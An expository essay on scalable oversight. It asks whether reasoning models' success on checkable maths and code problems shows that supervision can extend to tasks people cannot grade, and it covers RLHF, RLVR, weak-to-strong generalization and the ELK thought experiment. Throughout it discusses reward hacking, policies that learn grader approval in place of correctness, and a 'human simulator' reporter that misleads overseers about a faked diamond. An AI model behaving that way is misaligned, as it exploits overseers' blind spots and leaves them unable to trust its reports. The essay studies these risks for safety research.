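# Does success on checkable problems show that people can supervise AI beyond their own ability?

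## Supervision, checkable rewards and the meanings of "hard"

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge unaided. It is needed because the usual methods for shaping a language model's behaviour after its initial training on text depend on a person or program telling good answers from bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a program can often do this. Developers have used such programs to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and these models often solve harder problems than the ones they trained on. Some researchers see this as a working example of a more general strategy of training an AI on tasks people can grade and relying on it to perform well on tasks they cannot. Others think mathematics and code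 are special cases, because a correct check exists there however hard the problem is.

People on both sides speak of "hard" tasks, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

### Training on human judgement

The established way to make a language model follow instructions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe its standard form. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a second neural network that gives each answer a score, so that its scores reproduce the annotators' choices. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

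$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two answers have equal scores, annotators are equally likely to choose either one. If A scores one point higher, they choose A about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the policy, the model that produces the answers, to get high scores after subtracting a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with.

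Whatever the policy learns about quality in this way comes from the annotators. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, that this works well when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. Their example of where it would fail is a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. The reviewer could still choose between two such programs, and a reward model could still be fitted to that choice, but the choice would only record which program looked better.

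Optimization makes matters worse because training moves the policy toward whichever answers the reward model overrates, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the comparisons used to fit it. A reward model can therefore mislead even if it is accurate on average over the answers that annotators compared. Liu and colleagues distinguish the true usefulness of an answer, which nobody observes directly, from the score that stands in for it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy earns a high score without achieving what the developers meant the score to measure. Repetitive and wordy text is a familiar symptom. People recognize such text as bad, so developers can collect new comparisons and refit the reward model, but they cannot correct flaws this way if reviewers do not notice them.

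Jan Leike, who has worked on the problem at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes supervision more abstractly in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). He treats it as yes-or-no classification without access to the true labels, such as deciding whether a statement is true or whether a person came to harm somewhere in an agent's long run of actions. In his view, developers can train AI assistants that help people evaluate, for instance by pointing out flaws, or they can supervise only the tasks that people judge well and count on generalization for the rest. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he observes that people can still read and understand what current models produce. Once they cannot, he expects the work to resemble raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

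### Training on a check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the reward model out and puts a check in its place. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name. The check may match an answer against a stored one, run a program against unit tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. In its simplest form the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,v(x,y)\,], \qquad v(x,y) \in \{0,1\}$$

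Here *x* is a problem drawn from the training set *D*, *y* is an answer that the policy π with parameters θ generates, and *v* is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Because *v* is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that the policy's answer to a random training problem passes.

In practice, a developer lets the policy attempt a problem several times, for example eight. If two attempts pass, the estimated success rate is 0.25, and the update makes the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less probable. The size of each change depends on the attempt's reward minus a baseline, which is often the average reward over the attempts. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes a related weakness, which is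 that a correct proof with a single typo gets the same reward as nonsense.

The values 0 and 1 are a convention. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses −1 and +1, which turns a success rate *p* into an expected reward of 2*p* − 1 and leaves the best policy unchanged. *Tulu 3* used a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and subtracted a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model. With such a penalty, the scale of the reward matters, because a reward of 10 instead of 1 has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

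Their training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, a program extracted the final number from the model's text and compared it with the stored answer. The smaller of their two main models (8 billion parameters) improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K's test problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. The larger model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Adding a reward model's score to the check gave noisier results than the check alone.

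Liu and colleagues argue that switching from RLHF to RLVR changes the statistical problem. In RLHF the difficulty is estimating a hidden quantity from noisy and conflicting preferences, whereas in RLVR the reward is mostly clean and the difficulty is finding rare successes in a very large space of possible answers. The cleaner reward is a real gain, but some descriptions overstate it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that RLVR removes reward-model error and lists one remaining failure mode, answers that pass the check without being correct, as when a program exploits gaps in its unit tests. This failure mode is broad. Checking a final number does not test the reasoning that led to it. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as written, and a person still has to judge whether that theorem is the intended one.

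### Hard to solve, hard to check, systematically misjudged

A task is hard to solve when finding a good answer takes rare skill or a great deal of computation. In factoring, for example, anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but finding those two factors takes some searching. When the factors are primes of three hundred digits each, a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method can find them from their product in a practical time on ordinary computers. A training program can therefore grade factoring at any size. As the numbers grow, the policy becomes less likely to ever earn a reward, but the quality of the supervision does not change.

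A task is hard to check when telling a right answer from a wrong one is slow, expensive or uncertain. One example is a two-hundred-page proof that nobody has formalized, or rewritten in a language such as Lean so that a program can verify each step. Specialists might need months to read it, and one of them might miss a gap that another would catch. More readers or more time would help, and formalizing the proof would settle whether it is correct. Checking can also be harder than doing the task. Signatures came up as an example in the discussion at Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, since people can write their own in a second but a stranger may struggle to tell whether one is genuine.

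People systematically misjudge a task when they tend to err in the same direction. Suppose that nine reviewers each judge an answer correctly 70% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is then right about 90% of the time. If instead all nine share an assumption that makes them wrong on the same 30% of cases, the majority is wrong on those cases too, and ninety such reviewers would do no better than nine. In training, random mistakes in a reward partly cancel over many samples, but a shared mistake rewards the policy for the same wrong behaviour every time.

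Judging whether a safety experiment measures what it is meant to measure is a plausible example. If a model passes a test of honesty, researchers must decide whether the result reflects honesty or only the model's behaviour in that kind of test. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) places such judgements among those that people get systematically wrong. The most direct check would be to deploy the model where it could do serious damage and see what happens. Charlie Griffin of the same institute, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), calls such tasks "unsafe to verify", because the event that reveals a reviewer's mistake may be a catastrophe.

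Not everyone would put the example in that category. Leike claims that research, including alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), is easier to evaluate than to produce. Bowkis and colleagues support their placement largely with cases from the history of science, such as nineteenth-century physicists' long acceptance of the luminiferous aether, rather than with a measured error rate for people who review safety experiments. The category is sound enough, but how much safety research falls into it is an open empirical question.

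Experiments on "hard" problems seldom include questions that people answer confidently, unanimously and wrongly. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) list five things that might make a problem hard for people: it needs specialist training, it takes longer, solvers feel less certain of their answer, equally expert people disagree about an answer they all take to be objective, or the only reliable method is costly or noisy. They measure hardness by school grade, expert ratings, the cognitive skill a question requires, the length of question and answer, the number of reasoning steps, and one measure based on a model's own errors. None of these identifies questions that people confidently agree on but get wrong. Hardness also depends on who is solving the problem. Burns and colleagues used chess puzzle ratings, which reflect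 how human players fare, and warned that a puzzle easy for people can be difficult for a model.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following an earlier essay by Leike, arrange tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good.

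Under these definitions, people can reliably supervise some fuzzy tasks. Nobody can write down a complete rule for what counts as a bus in a photograph, yet people recognise buses easily and their labels make good training data. Bowkis and colleagues put much ordinary writing in the same class, and reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A model that writes good essays has therefore shown competence on a fuzzy task for which people could already supply a reliable training signal.

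Not every crisp task is easy to grade. The two-hundred-page proof is crisp because competent readers would eventually agree about it, but no program can grade it as it stands, and a hurried reader may miss a convincing error. If developers trained a policy on hurried readers' approval, they would select for convincing errors, and readers would start to make systematic mistakes on a task that had only been hard to check. Difficulty also depends on the judge. Researchers can make use of fuzzy tasks that a layperson can't judge but a specialist can judge with little difficulty. The layperson stands in for the overstretched supervisor, and the specialist supplies the correct answer.

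### Easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization

A developer who cannot get good labels for hard tasks can leave those tasks out of training or train on bad labels. Easy-to-hard generalization is good performance on hard tasks after training only on easier tasks with reliable labels. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model outperforms the weaker, error-prone supervisor whose labels it trained on, and the training tasks can be as hard as the test tasks. Training with RLVR on easy mathematics and then testing on hard mathematics is a test of easy-to-hard generalization, because the check is no less reliable than usual on the easy problems.

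The weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard settings are related. Burns and colleagues remark that a weak supervisor may naturally label easy examples correctly and hard ones badly. If someone could identify and discard the bad labels, the problem would become an easy-to-hard one. If no one can, the strong model may also learn the supervisor's errors. Those errors depend on the content of each example, so they are harder to remove than uniform random noise.

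Hase and colleagues measure easy-to-hard generalization by the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are the same model's scores on hard test questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no task-specific training. Suppose the model answers 50% of the hard questions correctly with no task-specific training, 62% after training on easy data, and 65% after training on hard data. SGR is then (62 − 50)/(65 − 50), or 80%. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100%.

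For weak-to-strong generalization, Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{Weak-to-strong} - \text{Weak}}{\text{Strong ceiling} - \text{Weak}}$$

"Weak" is the supervisor's own score, "weak-to-strong" is the strong model's score after training on the supervisor's labels, and "strong ceiling" is its score after training on correct labels. If these scores are 60%, 72% and 80%, PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6.

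The choice of baseline matters a good deal. Suppose the strong model in this last example would have scored 70% with no training. The weak labels then added 2 points out of a possible 10. Hase and colleagues used the untrained strong model as their baseline because they found that it can greatly outperform a trained weaker one. In chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong models trained on the labels of much weaker ones sometimes did worse than the same models without that training.

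Either ratio can also be high when performance is poor. If a model improves from 30% to 39% on hard questions, and hard training data would have brought it to 40%, its SGR is 90% even though it still gets most of the questions wrong. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, which happened on 11 of 19 types of image corruption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). It becomes meaningless when the supervisor beats the ceiling, as in some comparisons in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024).

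Both formulas need correct answers to the hard test questions, to score every model and to train the one that sets the upper limit. Researchers can therefore compute them only where somebody already has those answers and has kept them out of the supervised training, which rules out tasks that nobody can grade.

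## The inference from checkable to uncheckable tasks, step by step

A test of easy-to-hard generalization ends at the hardest problem that somebody can grade. The strategy of relying on generalization starts beyond that point, so anyone who cites the success of reasoning models in its support needs an argument to cover the rest of the distance. That argument has three premises:

1. Training on easy problems with a reliable check makes a model better at harder problems in the same domain.
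2. Tasks that people cannot grade lie further along the same scale of difficulty.
3. The model learns from this training to give correct answers, rather than answers that satisfy the grader.

If all three hold, a developer can train a model on tasks that people can grade and expect correct work on tasks that people can't. The argument fails if any one of them is false. If the scale does not extend from olympiad geometry to judging a safety experiment, success at geometry is weak evidence that the model will judge the experiment well. If the model has learned to satisfy its grader, greater ability will make it better at doing so, even where the grader is wrong.

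### The case for and against each premise

Difficulty transfer, the improvement on harder problems, has the most evidence. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data gave most of the benefit of training on hard data. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) had reward models choose the better of two answers. After fine-tuning on easy Raven's matrices, a kind of pattern-completion puzzle, the language model LLaMA-30B chose correctly on 75% of significantly harder ones, where guessing would give 50%. A common explanation is that a pretrained model already has much of the relevant ability and a little training brings it out.

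If training mostly brings out what a model absorbed from human text, it may help less with skills that human text barely records. The "harder" problems in these experiments were also limited to ones whose answers somebody could supply.

The best argument for a single scale is that the policy does not have access to the check while it works. Suppose no program can grade proofs of a theorem until somebody writes a formal version of the problem in Lean. The policy's ability to find a proof is the same before and after. Whether people can grade a task depends partly on their tools, and it is not obvious why a model should be competent only at tasks those tools can grade.

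Leike also said in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. If he is right, fewer tasks are too hard for people to grade than one might fear. Joe Carlsmith makes a narrower claim in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He thinks much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, but that other kinds of alignment research may be especially difficult to evaluate.

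The Monday-and-Friday argument works well for tasks that are only hard to check. It is weaker for tasks that people systematically misjudge, because the problems themselves often differ from checkable ones. A competition problem has a precise statement and one right answer. Suppose instead a model has to decide how likely its successor is to be dangerous, given ten research papers that all find the successor safe. Bowkis and colleagues use a similar example to show that the papers may share an unnoticed assumption, in which case they provide much less evidence than ten independent results would. Practice at long derivations might help a model look for such an assumption, but the question is hard because of the judgement it requires rather than the length of the derivation, and a score on harder mathematics does not measure that judgement.

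Researchers also treat checkable and uncheckable tasks differently when they plan their work. In a 2026 study of automated alignment research, Anthropic chose to work on failures such as deception and sycophancy partly because benchmarks already exist for many of them. It contrasted these with hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight.

The case that models learn correctness is strongest when the check is exact. If a program compares a final number with the right one, learning a grader's tastes or blind spots does not raise the model's score. Pretrained models also have to represent many facts to predict text well, so using those facts may be the simplest way to score highly.

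An exact check accepts all correct answers and no others, so a policy that produces whatever the grader will accept earns the same reward as one that produces correct answers. The difference appears when the same model moves to work that people grade by reading it, or that nobody grades. By then, training has already determined which policy the model learned, and the training scores don't show which one it was.

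### What a success on hard problems changes

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a success can establish. Suppose a developer trains a policy on easy problems and, before testing it further, assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three hypotheses: nothing transfers to harder problems, the policy has learned to give correct answers, or it has learned to give answers that graders approve. The developer then tests the policy on harder problems with a reliable answer key. The probability of success on this test is 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under each of the other two.

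Approval predicts success as strongly as correctness does because the answer key is right, and what the grader would accept is therefore the correct answer. By Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies each starting probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the result, then divides by the total:

$$P(H_i \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{success} \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

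The products are about 0.033, 0.267 and 0.267, which add up to 0.567. After the success, the hypotheses have probabilities of about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. The success is evidence that something transferred, because it raises the odds of that from 2:1 to 16:1, but correctness and approval remain equally likely.

More successes of the same kind would not break the tie. A second independent success would put the probability of each hypothesis at just under 0.5. Someone who began by thinking a model was five times as likely to have learned correctness as approval would still think so after a thousand successes, and someone who began with the opposite odds would keep those too. People who disagree about what reasoning models have learned can therefore accept every benchmark result and still disagree.

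A different item could separate them. Suppose the developer finds a question on which the grader is known to be wrong, and the policy answers it correctly with probability 0.8 if it learned correctness and 0.1 if it learned approval. A correct answer then favours correctness by 8 to 1. If we also assume that a policy with no transfer would get it right with probability 0.1, the whole calculation looks like this:

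| Hypothesis | At the start | After success on the hard tier | After a correct answer where the grader is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing transfers | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Learned correctness | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Learned grader approval | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

An incorrect answer has a probability of 0.2 if the policy learned correctness and 0.9 if it learned approval, so it would favour approval by 4.5 to 1. On these numbers, the developer can learn more about what the policy learned from one such item than from any number of ordinary hard problems. To use the item, however, the developer needs to know both the right answer and the grader's mistake. Mathematics with a sound answer key has no such items, and researchers have had to build them from graders with known faults.

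### A truthful reporter and a simulated human

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this ambiguity through a thought experiment. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a convincing fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor's internal state has to reflect the swap, because otherwise it could not have predicted the video, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

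The proposed remedy is a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can reliably label only scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened. The developer trains the reporter on those scenes and hopes for easy-to-hard generalization, meaning that the reporter will also answer truthfully about complicated scenes.

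Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's state into the terms people use, so if the state represents the diamond as gone, it answers "no". A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. In the simple scenes people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ on the undetectable fake, where the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel some of the training scenes, the training favors the simulator, which reproduces their mistakes, and penalizes the translator for answering correctly.

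Better labels could help separate the two reporters, but they would not rule out a third kind, which reaches the best conclusion any person could. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tampers with it in a way other people would miss, and labels the outcome from inside knowledge. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would miss the tampering, so its answer would not match the label. The third kind would pass this test because it checks for every trick people know, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

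Christiano and colleagues next suppose that AI assistants extend human understanding before anyone writes the labels. Their counterexample is that training a large network might find useful regularities more efficiently than any process of explanation could convey them to people. The predictor would then still contain knowledge that the labellers lack. Each improvement in the labels rules out one alternative to the truthful reporter, but each time they could describe another that gives true answers wherever the new labels apply.

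Another approach is to keep the same labels but change the training to favor the translator. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *ELK prize results*, considers rewarding a reporter if its answers are hard to predict or if they change readily with the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary a good deal without becoming more truthful.

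These arguments deal with the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. Their work supports treating the question as open, not concluding that training will produce a simulator. It also applies most directly where people provide the labels. A policy trained only against a mathematical answer key has had no human judge to simulate, although a real language model has learned a great deal about human judgement from its training text.

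### Confirmation needs an answer key

Every confirmed case of difficulty transfer depended on having answers to the hard problems, as do SGR and PGR. Without those answers, the developer in the calculation above could not have completed the first step.

Clymer and colleagues accept that, by definition, it is hard to know how well a model generalizes to hard-to-measure domains. They instead test generalization where it can be measured, much as engineers test aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets, all with answers available, on the theory that a method that generalizes well across these pairs is more likely to generalize well where nobody can check the answers.

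A finding by Clymer and colleagues suggests caution when a model trained on one kind of task scores well on another. After fine-tuning on Python programming instructions, LLaMA-30B judged answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy. To test whether this reflected a general grasp of what it means to follow an instruction, the researchers wrote new examples. In a simplified version of one, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without replying in capitals, even though a reply in capitals would earn $100. The reward models often failed on examples like this. They typically preferred whichever response was more probable as text, which had produced high scores on ordinary tests because good responses are usually more probable.

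These models were small by later standards and learned from labelled pairs rather than by reinforcement, so current reasoning models may not fail in the same way. But the failure does show that a model might learn something other than correctness or approval that still matches correctness on all the usual questions. Clymer and colleagues could detect this only because they knew the right answers to their trick questions. Even the better methods did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on six of their 15 most difficult test pairs.

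*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for staff at Anthropic, extends this point from answers to motives. It argues that developers can readily make a model generalize well when they can check how it generalizes and inspect its reasons. Most of the misaligned behaviour developers have found so far was easy to detect, often because the model wrote out its reasoning. Their success at correcting this behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about models that hide it better.

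Some questions can be checked only after the model has answered, when a forecast comes true or fails or an experiment settles what was then an open question. If models trained on checkable problems got many of these questions right, that would be better evidence for a single scale than success on another set of mathematics problems with a hidden answer key. The evidence would still come from a selected group of tasks, because it would leave out questions on which people stay confidently wrong.

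### Many small steps

The step from checkable to uncheckable tasks may not have to be made all at once. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that developers do not have to align a superintelligence directly. They need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. Because this research is their own field, they will be able to read and understand the model's work. The model can then work on aligning a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues, who doubt that such plans will succeed, describe a chain in which each generation of AI agents provides the evidence that the next is safe. The hope is that if the gap between generations stays small, each one will be able to do the research its successor requires.

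Experiments offer some support. Burns and colleagues had a weak model label data for a slightly stronger one, which then labelled data for a still stronger one. On chess puzzles, this chain generalized substantially better than a single large step, especially for the larger student models. They still concluded that the simple form of the method would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examined the danger that a strong model behaves well on matters its weak supervisor knows about and badly on others. Adding an intermediate model consistently reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. One likely reason for the reduction is that the intermediate model knew about some cases that the weakest model did not.

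Small losses can add up over a long chain. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each generation preserves 95% of the intended behaviour of the one before it, and that the losses at each step are independent. Ten steps then leave

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

or 60% of the original. Twenty steps leave 36%. To keep 95% over ten steps, each step would have to preserve about 99.5%.

The result depends heavily on whether the generations fail independently. If every generation fails on the same 5% of cases, ten steps still leave 95% of the original behaviour intact, but if each fails on a different 5%, they leave only 50%. When all generations share an error, however, none of them can detect it.

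Cutting a large step into smaller ones helps much only if the loss per step shrinks faster than the step size. Suppose a single jump loses 40%, leaving 60%. If a step one-tenth the size loses one-tenth as much, each step loses 4% and ten steps leave about 66%, which is only slightly better. If the loss falls with the square of the step size, each step loses 0.4% and ten steps leave about 96%. The chess results suggest that smaller steps can be worth taking, but we can't infer from them which pattern to expect for judgements about safety.

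All these figures assume that errors go uncorrected along the way. Experiments in which models teach themselves arithmetic show how much this matters. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model generated its own training data for longer and longer problems. Mistakes in the *n*-digit data led to more mistakes at *n* + 1 digits, and in failed runs they accumulated until performance collapsed. When the researchers introduced artificial errors, the model's accuracy held up to a certain point and then crashed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) reports severe degradation within a few rounds if nothing stops errors from accumulating. Its method largely prevented this with consistency checks that kept most mistakes out of the training data.

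Consistency checks work when a model's mistakes tend to differ from one another. A slip in carrying a digit is unlikely to recur identically when the model does the sum another way. If the model reaches the same wrong conclusion by every route, its answers will be consistent and the check will miss the error. With the invented figures, a check that repairs four-fifths of the new errors at each step would cut the loss per step from 5% to 1%, leaving about 90% after ten steps. If the same errors appear in every answer, the check repairs none of them, and ten steps leave about 60%, as before.

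Errors therefore shrink along the chain only if something outside it exposes them before the next generation learns from them. In mathematics, the answer key does this. Human reviewers can do it as long as they understand the work, and Leike's plan depends on their doing so at least until models reach human level at research. Past that point, deploying a model could still reveal a mistake, though perhaps only through a catastrophe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* considers relying instead on indirect measurements made before deployment. These are safer, but somebody has to judge how much they show, and that judgement may contain the same error that needs correcting.

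### When a student can exceed its supervisor

The small-steps plan also requires each student to be better than the model that taught it. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this can happen under certain conditions, even though the student's training rewards agreement with its teacher.

Lang and colleagues consider a classification task and examples that share the same true label, such as positive film reviews. The teacher mislabels a fraction α of these examples, where α is less than one half. Each example has neighbours, which are similar inputs such as paraphrases. The student should be robust, meaning that it usually gives an example and all its neighbours the same label. The wrongly labelled examples should also lie close to correctly labelled ones, a property that Lang and colleagues call expansion and measure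 with a number *c*. Roughly, if a large enough group of the relevant kind makes up some fraction of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must make up more than *c* times that fraction of the wrongly labelled ones.

With these conditions in place, and provided that the student fits its teacher's labels fairly well, its true error satisfies

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho \;+\; d \;+\; \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

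where *ρ* is the fraction of examples on which the student is not robust and *d* is the fraction on which it disagrees with the teacher.

The proof relies on a conflict between copying the teacher's mistakes and labeling similar reviews consistently. Suppose the teacher labels one review wrongly but labels most of its paraphrases correctly. A student that copies the mistake must either label near-identical reviews differently, which a robust student seldom does, or get the paraphrases wrong too, which increases its disagreement with the teacher. A robust student can therefore often keep its total disagreement lowest by contradicting the teacher on the one bad label.

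Suppose a teacher is wrong on 20% of examples and a fully robust student disagrees with it on 15%. With *c* = 0.8, the bound on the student's error is 0.15 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2), or 11%, so the student is guaranteed to make fewer errors than its teacher. With *c* = 0.1, the bound rises to 32%, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. At *c* = 0, it is 35%, the sum of the disagreement and the teacher's error, which is a bound that holds without the theorem.

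Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a simple rule as the teacher. The rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives it no label. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time. They estimated expansion at 0.85, their bound on the student's error was 5%, and the student's error in the worst of five training runs was 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time. Estimated expansion was only 0.50, and the bound was 37%, so it didn't guarantee that the student would improve on the teacher. The student's worst error was 35%, slightly higher than the teacher's.

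Systematic error breaks the expansion assumption. Suppose a human grader is wrong about every scene in which the diamond is a perfect fake. The neighbours of such a scene also contain perfect fakes, so the grader mislabels them too. Few correctly labelled examples lie nearby to correct the student's mistake, so *c* is close to zero. If the developer treats these scenes as a class of their own, the requirement that α be below one half fails as well. A student can then learn the error as a simple, consistent pattern without being penalised in training, which is what the human simulator does. Losing the guarantee doesn't prove that the student will inherit the error, since the actual value can be far below an upper bound. But this explanation of how students improve on their teachers gives no reason to expect improvement here.

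Later theory has looked for other conditions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces expansion to overlap points, examples that contain both a simple pattern the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can learn. If people's labels are wrong whenever the harder pattern matters, such points won't teach it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a family of results of the form

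$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

in which misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. A student that reproduces the labels exactly has no misfit and therefore no guaranteed gain. The same paper objects that earlier work leaves the remainder ε largely implicit, which makes it hard to say when the guarantee applies.

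Many of these results depend on something that keeps the student from learning the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual assumptions: a student with greater capacity, heavier or different regularization (a penalty that discourages complicated fits), or stopping training early. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed small image-recognition networks and found that, with plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on biased weak labels does not converge on the truth, however many labels it receives.

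Li and Cai (2026) formalize the tie between hypotheses in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They study students that fit a linear model to minimize squared error. Such a student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. The paper constructs two situations with the same inputs, supervisors' labels and resulting student, but different correct answers. The student's squared error is 3 units lower than its supervisor's in one situation and 1 unit higher in the other. A developer cannot tell which situation is real from any amount of unlabelled data, and in at least one of the two, any method without correct labels will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student improved. A limited number of correct labels would settle the question. The number needed depends on the supervisors' disagreements and on how clear the difference is, not on the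 size of the student.

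## Experiments that withhold the answers to hard problems

Researchers who have the answers to hard problems can train a model as though they didn't. They sort problems by difficulty, train the model on labels for the easy ones only, and use the hard labels to score it. This imitates the position of a developer who can grade easy tasks but not hard ones, except that the researchers find out how well the training worked. The claim that supervision on easy tasks generalizes to hard ones comes largely from studies of this kind published in 2023 and 2024. Later studies with finer measures of difficulty, or with more misleading test questions, have been less encouraging.

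### Answering harder questions

Hase and colleagues used four public question sets. ARC has 4,521 multiple-choice science questions from American schools, and their selection from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, has 1,746 science and mathematics questions at high-school or college level. StrategyQA has 2,290 yes-or-no trivia questions that each require several facts, and they took 8,792 word problems from GSM8K. They had seven measures of hardness and applied to each set the ones it had annotations for. In GSM8K, for example, they called a problem easy if its solution took two or three steps and hard if it took six to eleven. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a question could be hard by one measure and easy by another.

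They adapted their main model, Llama-2-70B, in three ways. They put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, fitted a linear classifier to the model's internal activations, or trained a small set of added weights. The last two methods used only 160 training questions, because more would have left too few hard questions for the test.

On ARC and MMLU, easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones. Models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters recovered similar shares of the supervision gap, but the share shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, Hase and colleagues recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. When they deliberately mislabeled 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones did. Experts' error rates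 on difficult science questions make these labeling error rates plausible.

One objection is that the model had already learned the hard material in pretraining, since ten third-grade questions cannot teach college physics. Hase and colleagues agree that the examples mostly brought out existing knowledge. They ruled out only the simplest version of this explanation, that the examples only showed the model the answer format, because trivial questions in the same format gave different results.

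Bringing out knowledge a model already has would itself be useful for scalable oversight if people cannot grade how the model uses it. It would be more damaging if the test questions and their answers had appeared in the pretraining text, which Hase and colleagues could not rule out. If a few examples of any difficulty are enough to make a model reproduce memorized answers, easy examples will work as well as hard ones, and the gap recovered will be close to 100% without any generalization from easy to hard.

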